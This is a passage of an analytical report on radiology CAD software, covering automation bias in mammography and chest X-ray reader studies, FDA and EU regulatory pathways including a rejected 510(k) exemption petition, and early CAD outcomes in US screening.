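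Scores can make false marks reassuring. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, on 60 mammograms. They read the mammograms unaided first and six weeks later with a commercial product from Lunit, which outlined every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. On 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three false prompts, two scored 35% and one 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on it unaided, but only two did with the prompts. The readers probably took the low scores to mean that the spots were harmless.

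In Pesapane's experiment, the rate at which readers followed wrong advice fell when a heat map accompanied the recommendation, from 36.1% to 17.8% with the advice first and from 33.9% to 17.2% with the advice second. But the session with heat maps came last, so the readers had more practice by then. The researchers had also altered the category, and if they left the map unchanged, it would sometimes have contradicted the category. A real error gives no such clue, because the map and the score come from the same calculation. In a 2023 pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, mammography readers who received different kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in their errors. In the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a map can make a wrong assessment more convincing and should only prompt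 another look.

### Searching less where there is no mark

In Taib and colleagues' study, false prompts did little harm, but on the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that they also made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), at 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the readers' misses to reduced search effort. A 6% change in fixations seems too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

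Readers may have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women because they recalled fewer women on the second reading, regardless of the software. The study can't rule this out, because everyone read unaided first and no group read the cases twice without software. The test set was also small, and the readers had little experience with AI.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports an eye-tracking study of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in which readers had a higher average AUC with AI support. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas the software had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This narrower search helps when the cancer is in a flagged area and does harm when it is elsewhere.

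Older software may have had the same influence. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014), 20 readers read 100 sets of mammograms with and without ImageChecker's marks. With the marks, the average time for the whole set fell from 127 to 104 minutes, while accuracy did not change significantly. The readers may have searched more efficiently, or they may have searched less.

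Whether the marks help overall depends on how many cancers the software detects. Suppose it marks 900 of 1,000 cancers. At the rates in Taib's study, readers would find 39 of the 100 unmarked cancers instead of 71, a loss of 32. To offset this, the marks must lead readers to 32 of the 900 marked cancers, or 3.6%, that they would otherwise have missed. If the software marks only 700 cancers, the loss is 96 and the share needed rises to 13.7%. At the 38% sensitivity that Baker and colleagues measured for ImageChecker on architectural distortion, it is 52%. Rates from a small test set may not hold in a clinic, but the calculation shows why a product can help with one type of lesion and do harm with another.

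### Weighing the software against one's own judgement

Even software that outperforms most radiologists may not make them more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding, with or without a research network's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, so accuracy here means agreement with experts.

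The network had an AUC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18.3% closer to the network's, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the network did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. The predictions improved accuracy when the network gave a finding a probability near zero, or when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when the network gave an intermediate probability, or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there.

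Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combine the two sources with a formula for the odds of disease, p / (1 − p):

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the software's evidence) + d · log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence that the software adds to their own. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the software too little weight (b smaller than d) and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

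In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 1. The software's prediction would multiply those odds by 4 if it were independent evidence, but it rests largely on the same shadow, so it should multiply them by only 1.5, giving a probability of 60%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent but gives it half weight multiplies the odds by √4, or 2, giving 67%. This radiologist underweights the prediction but still moves too far towards it, because they count the shadow twice. These two errors together may explain why radiologists look sceptical in some experiments and gullible in others.

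Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the software alone, unless radiologists get better at combining the software's output with their own reading. Training could help, since a reader who combined the two perfectly would have reached an AUC of 0.88. The proposal to leave cases with high-confidence results to the software also assumes that this confidence is justified, which may not be true on a new scanner or at a new hospital.

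### Who gains and who loses

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data on 140 of the same radiologists to study which of them benefit from the software. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in a radiologist's average error with the software ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points. Errors without the software ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest images and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited.

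Weaker readers did not reliably benefit more from the software than stronger readers. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will probably do better on them next time, with or without software, so measuring skill and the software's effect on the same cases makes weak readers seem to benefit most. When Yu and colleagues used separate sets of cases for the two measurements, this pattern disappeared.

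This seems to conflict with the experiments on wrong advice, where experience did help. In Pesapane's study, when wrong advice was shown first, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on cancers, while the accuracy of those who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. One possible explanation is that inexperienced readers gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, and the two effects cancel in an average.

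### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects readings made with the software, but long use could also weaken radiologists' ability to read without it. Measuring this loss of skill requires testing the same radiologists unaided before and after long use. The experiments by Dratsch, Taib and Pesapane could not do this because none followed readers for more than a few months. Direct evidence from radiology is scarce, so the concern is based mainly on how trainees use the output.

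Judging whether a mark is correct seems to take the same skill as reading an image without marks. In Jung's study, trainees who had spent at least four weeks on breast imaging raised their sensitivity from 75.2% to 80.0% when they used the marks. For trainees without this experience, sensitivity stayed at 75.6% and specificity fell from 76.2% to 70.0%. The groups were small, and the differences could be due to chance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees sometimes kept their category after seeing the output and changed only how confident they felt. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, which they could do without looking at the image again. A trainee who always works this way could become more confident without becoming better at reading. Pesapane therefore wants trainees to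 form their own reading before they open the output, and to record every case where they disagree with the software.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the software

Legal risk gives radiologists a further reason to agree with the software. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% held the radiologist liable when the software had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, compared with 50.0% when the software had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

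AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when told about the software's errors. When they learned that half of the software's flags were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In a hospital where disease is rare, far more than half of all flags may be false, so a record of the hospital's own rate of false flags could matter to a radiologist's defence.

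How a radiologist uses the software can also affect how jurors judge a missed finding. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a mock trial with nearly 300 jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Participants in both studies judged written cases, whereas a real jury would also hear expert witnesses. Michael Bernstein, a Brown researcher who worked on both, told Penn State that perceptions of AI are changing quickly along with the technology.

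These attitudes encourage radiologists to accept doubtful marks, because an unnecessary recall is easier to defend than dismissing a cancer that the software flagged. They don't similarly encourage radiologists to search unmarked areas, because jurors were more lenient when the software had also missed the abnormality.

### When a human check makes errors safe

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, measured how much a human check corrects. Either a radiologist or a commercial product from Hera-MI, whose staff took part in the study, first marked the mammograms of 220 women. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with those marks in view and made the final decision. Counted by breast, and with both kinds of first reader together, the results were:

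| First reader's result | Number | Second reader's response |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | Corrected 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found 20 (38%) |
| Cancer found | 316 | Dismissed 13 (4%) |
| Healthy breast cleared | 998 | Raised a false alarm on 55 (6%) |

The check therefore removed about half of the false alarms and recovered fewer than four in ten missed cancers. The radiologists were more critical of the software than of colleagues. Their odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether a person or the software had read first, and 13.6% when they did not. But the software had found all 13 cancers that they wrongly dismissed.

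The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial found similar scepticism in routine screening. Two radiologists and Lunit's software read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. According to DOTmed, clinicians recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the software identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers think this behaviour may hide part of the software's benefit.

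Radiologists catch the software's errors best when the errors are easy to see. Sossavi's second readers overturned 63% of the software's false marks on coarse, harmless calcifications, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses, which anyone can mistake for cancer. When the software leaves a lesion unmarked, either because it never found the lesion or because a filter deleted the mark, the reader has no mark to check.

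Readers also need time to examine the images. In Taib's study, the median reading took 25 seconds when there were no prompts and 34 seconds when there were four or more, so readers spent the least time on images where any cancer would have been unmarked. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that readers under time pressure may rely on mental shortcuts even when a heat map is available.

Reading the images before seeing the software's output is the best protection against lesions the software fails to mark, provided that the reader does not drop a suspicion because the software shows nothing there. This first read takes as long as reading without software, which removes much of the reason for buying a product meant to save time.

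Taib and colleagues advise developers to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers tend to dismiss false prompts. They also want no increase in prompts, because more prompts slow reading. A developer cannot do both by adjusting the threshold of a given algorithm.

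## Tests before approval and the rules that require them

Before selling a CAD product, a manufacturer must show a regulator that the product works, usually through two kinds of experiment. A standalone test runs the software by itself on images for which experts have determined the correct answers. In a reader study, radiologists read the same images with and without the software, so the study also captures some of what happens when they accept, dismiss or rely on its marks.

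### The standalone test

Manufacturers start by collecting images that they did not use for training. A random sample would contain very little disease. At five cancers per 1,000 women, finding 100 cancers would take 20,000 mammograms. Manufacturers therefore add diseased cases, a practice called enrichment, and might test on 100 women with cancer and 200 without.

Experts then establish the reference standard for each image, including the location of every abnormality if the software marks locations. The manufacturer freezes the software and its threshold and fixes the rule for what counts as a hit. It then runs the software on all the images and calculates the results with confidence intervals.

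Enrichment makes the share of flags that are correct look much higher than it will be in a clinic. Enrichment alone doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, but the choice of cases does. Every biopsied cancer is one that somebody found, so a collection of them contains few that are hard for everyone to detect. MammoReader, for instance, did better on its maker's own collection than on a consecutive series.

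Testing repeatedly on the same images also inflates results. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a program, each with a true sensitivity of 80% and each missing different cancers, and tests them all on the same 100 scans that show cancer. The scores will typically vary by about four percentage points either way by chance, and the best version will score about 87%. Reporting that score would overstate the program's sensitivity by about seven points. The FDA's guidance on detection software has a separate section on reusing test data.

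Even a perfectly run standalone test cannot show how much the software would help a radiologist. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers, and two products also find 80 each. Product A finds 65 of the radiologist's 80 and 15 of the 20 the radiologist missed, while product B finds 78 and 2. The products have the same sensitivity, but A could lead the radiologist to 15 more cancers and B to only 2.

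### The reader study

Performance differs more between radiologists than most software changes it, so a reader study compares each radiologist's performance with and without the software. In the usual design, every radiologist reads every case twice, once each way. According to RAPS, health authorities often expect this "fully crossed" design, known as a multi-reader, multi-case study.

A gap between the two readings, called the washout, gives readers time to forget the cases. Some readers should start with the software and others without it. If everyone reads unaided first, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the effect of reading the cases a second time.

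Each reader rates how suspicious each case is, which gives one AUC with the software and one without. The main result is the average difference over all R readers:

Δ = (1/R) · Σ (AUC with software − AUC without software)

Its confidence interval has to allow for two kinds of chance, because another group of readers or another set of cases would have given a different answer. Roughly,

variance of Δ = a/R + b/C + e/(R·C)

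where C is the number of cases, a reflects how much the benefit varies between readers, b how much it varies between cases, and e the remaining inconsistency. Take invented values of a = 0.0015, b = 0.06 and e = 0.9. With 15 readers and 300 cases the variance is 0.0005, and the 95% interval extends about 0.044 either side of Δ. Ten times as many readers would narrow it only to about 0.030, because the term b/C depends on the cases alone.

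A reader study takes place in a laboratory. The readers know that no patient depends on their answers and that the test cases include far more disease than their usual worklists. They use the software for only a few sessions, too few for habits to form, and the study does not follow patients to see whether finding disease earlier helped them.

### Fujifilm's lung nodule software, step by step

The FDA cleared Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI on 27 May 2026. The software uses a trained network to find nodules of 4 mm or larger on the low-dose CT scans used in lung cancer screening, and draws a box around each one it detects. The boxes are on the screen from the start of the reading. The company's summary, which the FDA (2026) publishes with its clearance letter, reports both a standalone test and a reader study.

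Fujifilm collected 300 scans from three regions of the United States, 100 with at least one nodule and 200 without. Three thoracic radiologists decided by majority where the nodules were. Fifteen other thoracic radiologists read all the scans with and without the software, in random order and at least four weeks apart, for a total of 9,000 readings.

| | Without software | With software | Difference |
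|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.768 (0.727–0.809) | 0.835 (0.799–0.872) | 0.067 |
| AUC counting only correct locations | 0.723 (0.679–0.767) | 0.800 (0.758–0.841) | 0.076 |

Shown one scan with a nodule and one without, the average reader would rank them correctly about 84 times in 100 with the software and 77 times without it. The measure in the second row gives credit only when the reader points to the right place, so the gain did not come from lucky guesses elsewhere in the lung. Readers also saved about 46 seconds per scan.

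The slight overlap between the two AUC intervals does not make the difference doubtful, because each interval includes uncertainty about which readers and scans Fujifilm chose, and most of that uncertainty cancels when the same people read the same scans twice. The summary gives no interval for the difference, only a p-value below 0.001. This means the difference is at least 3.3 standard errors from zero, so its 95% interval is no wider than about 0.03 to 0.11.

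In the standalone test, the software found 78.3% of the nodules (95% interval 71.0% to 84.8%) and made 0.76 false marks per scan. Readers who see the boxes from the start may search the rest of the lung less carefully, and the published results do not show how many of the nodules missed by the software they found. Fujifilm concludes that the software "significantly improves radiologist sensitivity", but the summary gives no figure for the readers' sensitivity. A higher AUC could also come from clearing more healthy scans.

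The reference standard was expert opinion, so a box around a real nodule would count as a false mark if only one of the three panel members had seen the nodule. The standard also covered nodules, most of which are harmless, rather than cancers, so the study cannot show whether radiologists with the software would find more cancers or only send more people for follow-up scans.

The scans came from machines by Canon, GE, Philips and Siemens, but only 13 of those with nodules came from Canon machines and 15 from Philips machines. If the software had found 10 nodules out of 13, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 50% to 92%. With a range that wide, the test could miss a weakness on one maker's scanners as large as the one Blum and colleagues found in mammography. The published breakdown includes slice thickness, which ran from 1 to 3 mm, but not the reconstruction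 kernel, which had a large effect on the results of AVIEW LCS. It lists 141 of the 300 patients as white and five as Black, and gives no race for the other 154, although the summary calls the group "racially diverse".

All 15 readers were chest specialists, but the label allows any radiologist to use the software. Generalists might gain either more or less than these specialists did. In the study by Yu and colleagues, specialisation did not predict who benefited.

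### What the first mammography products had to show

Fujifilm's evidence is far more direct than what the FDA accepted for the first CADe products. The main estimate for ImageChecker was that radiologists would find about 88 of every 100 cancers with the software, compared with about 80 without it. MammoReader's maker ran one study of the possible benefit and a separate one of the downside, both described in Innolitics' copy of the approval summary.

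The benefit study began with 327 women with breast cancer whose previous screening mammogram had been read as negative. Three radiologists looked at each earlier mammogram, knowing where the cancer later appeared. They judged whether a lesion was visible and whether they would have recalled the woman if somebody had pointed it out. All three would have acted in 53 cases, two of them in 56 and one in another 56. The company weighted each case by the share of radiologists who would have acted:

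53 + 56 × 2/3 + 56 × 1/3 = 109

The software had marked 39, 41 and 26 of these lesions, so the same calculation gives 75. The company concluded that about 23% of the women (75 of 327) could have had their cancers found an average of 14 months earlier. The FDA warned in its summary that this estimate may be too high, because the radiologists already knew the outcome. The calculation also assumes that a radiologist in a clinic would respond to a correct mark among several false ones as these reviewers did to a lesion they knew was cancer.

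In the recall study, ten radiologists read 300 consecutive screening mammograms, each reading half with the software's marks and half without. They completed their ordinary review before learning whether they would see any marks. The software made 1,099 marks, nearly all of them false. The recall rate was 18.1% with the marks and 15.1% without, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 5).

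Individual readers differed widely from that average. With the marks, six radiologists recalled more women, three recalled fewer and one recalled the same number. Recall rates rose most for the two who read the fewest mammograms a year, from about 20% to 30%. The ten radiologists made 45 more recalls in total with the marks, but attributed only nine recalls to them in their optional notes. They may not have noted every recall the marks prompted, or some of the difference may be due to chance.

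The FDA judged the extra recalls acceptable in return for earlier detection. But neither study counted how many cancers radiologists found with and without the marks, so the FDA had a measurement of the extra recalls but only an estimate of the benefit from earlier detection.

### How US law sorts the products

US law puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only meet ordinary rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices must also meet requirements written for their type, called special controls. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, regardless of its risk.

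A manufacturer can avoid class III through the 510(k) route by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate, it can ask the FDA to create a new class II category, a procedure called De Novo classification. The first product in the category can then serve as a predicate for later ones. The FDA can also move a whole type of device to a lower class.

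CAD products have come into class II by all of these routes.

| Type | Regulation | How it reached class II | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe for mammograms, breast ultrasound, and lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays | 892.2070 | The FDA moved it down from class III in 2020 | Readers perform better with the software |
| CADe for lung CT, colon CT and chest X-rays | 892.2050 | Treated as image-processing software | Guidance recommends a standalone assessment and, where needed, a clinical one |
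| CADx for lesions that may be cancer | 892.2060 | De Novo, starting with QuantX in 2017 | Reader study |
| CADt | 892.2080 | De Novo, starting with Viz.AI Contact in 2018 | Effective triage, for example faster review, plus a standalone test |
| CADe/x | 892.2090 | De Novo, in force since 2018 | Better detection and diagnosis by readers |

The FDA's order on triage software, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020), lists five risks. One is that moving some patients up the queue delays others, and another is that doctors use a triage flag as a diagnosis. The FDA relies on testing and labelling to control both.

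FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved products like MammoReader out of class III in February 2020. Manufacturers no longer need premarket approval, but they must show that readers perform better with the device, which MammoReader's maker never did directly. They must also include enough cases from important groups, such as different scanners and types of lesion, to estimate performance in each. The FDA refused one commenter's request to require data from clinical use as well, noting that it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a radiologist who misses an unmarked cancer sees no malfunction and has little reason to file a report.

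An FDA order of June 2025, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis*, wrote the CADe/x category into the regulations. The class II classification had applied since May 2018, so little changed for manufacturers of CADe/x software. Carey's AuntMinnie article, *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, nevertheless described the order as a move from class III to class II.

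Synapse Lung Nodule AI shows how uneven the scheme is. It is detection software, but because it works on lung CT, it belongs to the second row of the table, with general software for processing and measuring medical images. The special controls in that row's regulation are voluntary standards for things such as image formats. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) and its companion guidance recommend testing such software with readers. They are not binding, but a company that ignored them would have to convince the FDA by other means.

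### Chains of predicates

In a 510(k), the manufacturer compares its product with the predicate feature by feature. Fujifilm chose Riverain Technologies' ClearRead CT as its predicate. ClearRead CT targets nodules of 5 mm and above and creates a second copy of the scan with the blood vessels suppressed, which the radiologist compares with the original. Fujifilm's software targets nodules from 4 mm and works on the original scan. According to the summary, none of the differences raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The summary does not compare the two products' accuracy.

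After a series of such comparisons, a new product can differ greatly from the first one in its category. RevealAI-Lung, a CADx product that the FDA (2026) cleared in January, scores lung nodules on CT. Its predicate, Optellum's software, does the same, but the category began with QuantX, which scores breast lesions on MRI. RevealAI-Lung and its predicate also differ in coverage, for example of scans with contrast dye and entirely hazy nodules. The developer trained RevealAI-Lung on nodules from a lung cancer screening trial, yet the label excludes screening and covers only nodules that doctors find by chance on other scans. This makes the reader study especially important, and its patients should resemble those the label describes.

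Small losses could also add up along a chain of predicates. If each product could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the fifth product could be eight points less sensitive than the first. Where the special controls require that readers improve, each manufacturer has to show that radiologists do better with its product than without it, which limits the decline. That protection is weaker when a company compares an update only with its own previous version, as Siemens did when it replaced most of Lung CAD's hand-designed steps with neural networks.

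### Changes agreed in advance

A company that retrains its network may need another 510(k) for the new version. To avoid this, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an FDA order published in the Federal Register in June 2026, names a category of measurement software that comes with such a plan.

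These plans suit improvements that a company can foresee, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. They work less well for unexpected faults, like the chest drain shortcut, because the tests agreed in advance would catch such a fault only if they included the right patients. In a comment to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) said the plans were voluntary and inconsistently used. It wants them to be compulsory, and it wants both radiologists and manufacturers to have a way to report changes in performance.

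The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from these requirements by removing it from the legal definition of a device, but the exemption does not cover software that acquires, processes or analyses medical images. The FDA issued new guidance on decision support in January 2026, but guidance cannot change this statutory condition. A program that looks up the recommended follow-up for a nodule diameter typed in by a radiologist may qualify for the exemption, but one that measures the nodule on the scan does not.

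### The petition to skip the 510(k)

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software looks for many findings on X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA to exempt some later products from the 510(k). The request covered CADx, CADt, CADe/x and the CADe products in regulation 892.2070. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, these categories make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

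*Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (FDA, 2025) sets out the conditions. A company would need at least one earlier clearance. For a triage product it would have to be for triage, but for the other three types a clearance in any of them would be enough, so a company with one cleared CADe product could have launched a CADx product without review. The company would also have to monitor its products after sale, supply them only to hospitals that train their staff, and publish more information. All the special controls would still apply, but the FDA would not check the test results before the product went on sale.

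The law lets the FDA exempt a class II device from the 510(k) requirement if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. One factor the agency considers is whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. If the FDA does not answer an exemption petition within 180 days, the law treats it as granted. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives 22 October as the date that petition was submitted, so the deadline was about 20 April 2026.

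Harrison.ai's main argument was about delay. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the decision, the company says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It argues that the evidence the FDA demands does not suit software that covers more than 100 findings. It also endorses a suggestion from the public comments that standalone tests should replace reader studies as the main evidence, since radiologists check the output anyway.

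The cost argument has some merit. In a study like Fujifilm's, 15 readers each read 100 diseased cases twice to test one kind of finding. Testing 100 findings this way could take up to 10,000 diseased cases and 300,000 readings, not counting healthy cases. Some patients have several findings, which would reduce the total, but there would still be more than radiologists could easily read.

The argument that radiologists will check the output is much weaker. Radiologists in Pesapane's experiment followed about a third of the wrong recommendations, and those in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did not become more accurate on average when they used a network that outperformed most of them. A standalone test would not have measured either effect. The American College of Radiology (2026) similarly suggested in its comment that proof that the software improves doctors' reading may matter less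 if only qualified doctors use it. The experiments on experienced readers are also evidence against that.

Otherwise the College was wary, as its members worried that the work of checking products would pass to hospitals, which are not paid for it and, if they are small, lack the staff. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, the main source of information about these products. Without them, nobody outside Fujifilm could have noticed that its study included so few nodules from Canon scanners. If the FDA did grant the petition, the College wanted public summaries and compulsory participation in a national registry that compares performance across hospitals.

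RSNA opposed the exemption. It argued that radiology software can fail without users noticing, by missing findings or putting a scan in the wrong place in the queue, and that success with one product does not carry over to another used on different images and patients.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026 in a letter to Rubrum Advising, which had filed it for Harrison.ai. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the letter and reports that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed the petition. One reason for the refusal was that an earlier clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing even the cleared product, let alone the next one. Another was that detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) software need different tests. A CADe test checks whether the software finds lesions, while a CADx test checks whether its score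 is right for a lesion that the user has already chosen. The petition had treated the two kinds of software as interchangeable because their special controls share the same key elements, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a harmful change. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell whether the mark is correct without a biopsy, so the patient may be harmed before anyone knows the software was wrong. This is probably the FDA's strongest reason, because detection before harm is specifically part of the legal test. In the Scottish study of Mia, the jump in the recall rate was visible in monthly totals but could not have been seen in a single case. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency considered itself legally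 unable to grant the exemption.

Both sides cite the same statistic from the letter. Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) application in one CAD category on hold, and each time the reasons included problems with the testing or its results. Many of those companies already had a cleared CAD product. To the FDA, this shows that experienced companies still submit flawed tests. Harrison.ai argues that if every application fails at first, the requirements are wrong. The statistic fits either reading, so it would help to know how many products turned out to be less accurate than the company had first reported, and how many the company changed before clearance. Harrison.ai notes that the FDA does not systematically track how often companies drop findings from a product to get it cleared.

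The FDA suggested that Harrison.ai use change plans. Harrison.ai replied that these do not solve its problem, because a finding added under a plan would have to meet the same standard of evidence. After the refusal, all the products in the petition still need a 510(k). The petition did not cover Fujifilm's lung CT software.

### The European route

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, places software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A certification company called a notified body, rather than a central agency, examines the manufacturer's quality system and clinical evidence, and the manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product. The regulation requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for class III and implantable devices, so a European hospital often has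 less information about a product than an American one. Hospitals also cannot tell from the CE mark how a product compares with its rivals, and the nine CE-marked products in the British pneumothorax test differed widely in sensitivity.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body has to check. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new starting dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices.

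### Software that writes the report

Software that drafts a radiology report does not fit any of the US categories well. CADe, CADx and CADt each cover only a narrow task. The closest is CADe/x, which covers detecting and describing specific findings, but a draft report also contains sentences such as "the lungs are clear", which in effect rule out dozens of conditions at once. A manufacturer would probably have to request a new category through the De Novo procedure. Aidoc's First Read has a Breakthrough designation, but that does not determine which category it would enter or what Aidoc would have to prove.

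The usual tests also need changing for draft reports, because a draft has no score and therefore no threshold to adjust or AUC to calculate. Two correct reports can use different words, so experts have to decide what counts as an error and how serious it is, since naming the wrong side of the body matters more than an awkward phrase. The American College of Radiology takes part in the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists rate draft reports from general-purpose and specialised models. These ratings can show which drafts radiologists prefer, but a radiologist who overlooks a small nodule may give a high rating to a fluent draft that also leaves it out.

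A reader study could compare the reports that radiologists sign with and without a draft. Omissions would be the hardest errors to catch because a missing sentence, like a missing mark, draws no attention. The test set would therefore need drafts with known omissions, and the main outcome would be how many of those drafts the radiologists signed unchanged.

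## What happened when the systems were used on patients

The fullest evidence on whether CAD helps patients comes from breast screening, where registries record cancers diagnosed after a mammogram, including those the radiologist missed.

### Early CAD in American clinics

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded research network, links mammography records in several US states to cancer registries. Fenton and colleagues used its data for their 2007 study of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker during that time, and the table compares those seven before and after the change.

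| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Mammograms of women with cancer | 438 | 156 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With CAD, radiologists recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 and doctors performed about three more biopsies per 1,000, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose, though this could be chance, because the CAD period included so few cancers. Even if the rise was real, the researchers calculated that finding each extra cancer took about 157 more recalls and 15 more biopsies.

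The facilities chose whether to buy CAD, so other things may have changed at the same time. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for the women's age and breast density and for the radiologists' experience, and leaving out the first three months of CAD use made little difference to the results. They knew which facilities had the software but not whether a radiologist had used it on a given mammogram. They also compared all readings with CAD to all readings without it, and the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without. That comparison is weaker because most of the readings without CAD came from facilities that never bought it, where the women were older and the radiologists more experienced.

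In 2011 Fenton's group published a larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, which covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023), radiologists using CAD recalled more healthy women but did not find a larger share of the cancers, and the invasive cancers they found were neither smaller nor at an earlier stage. Fenton's group concluded that CAD might have "little or no impact on breast cancer mortality", according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*.

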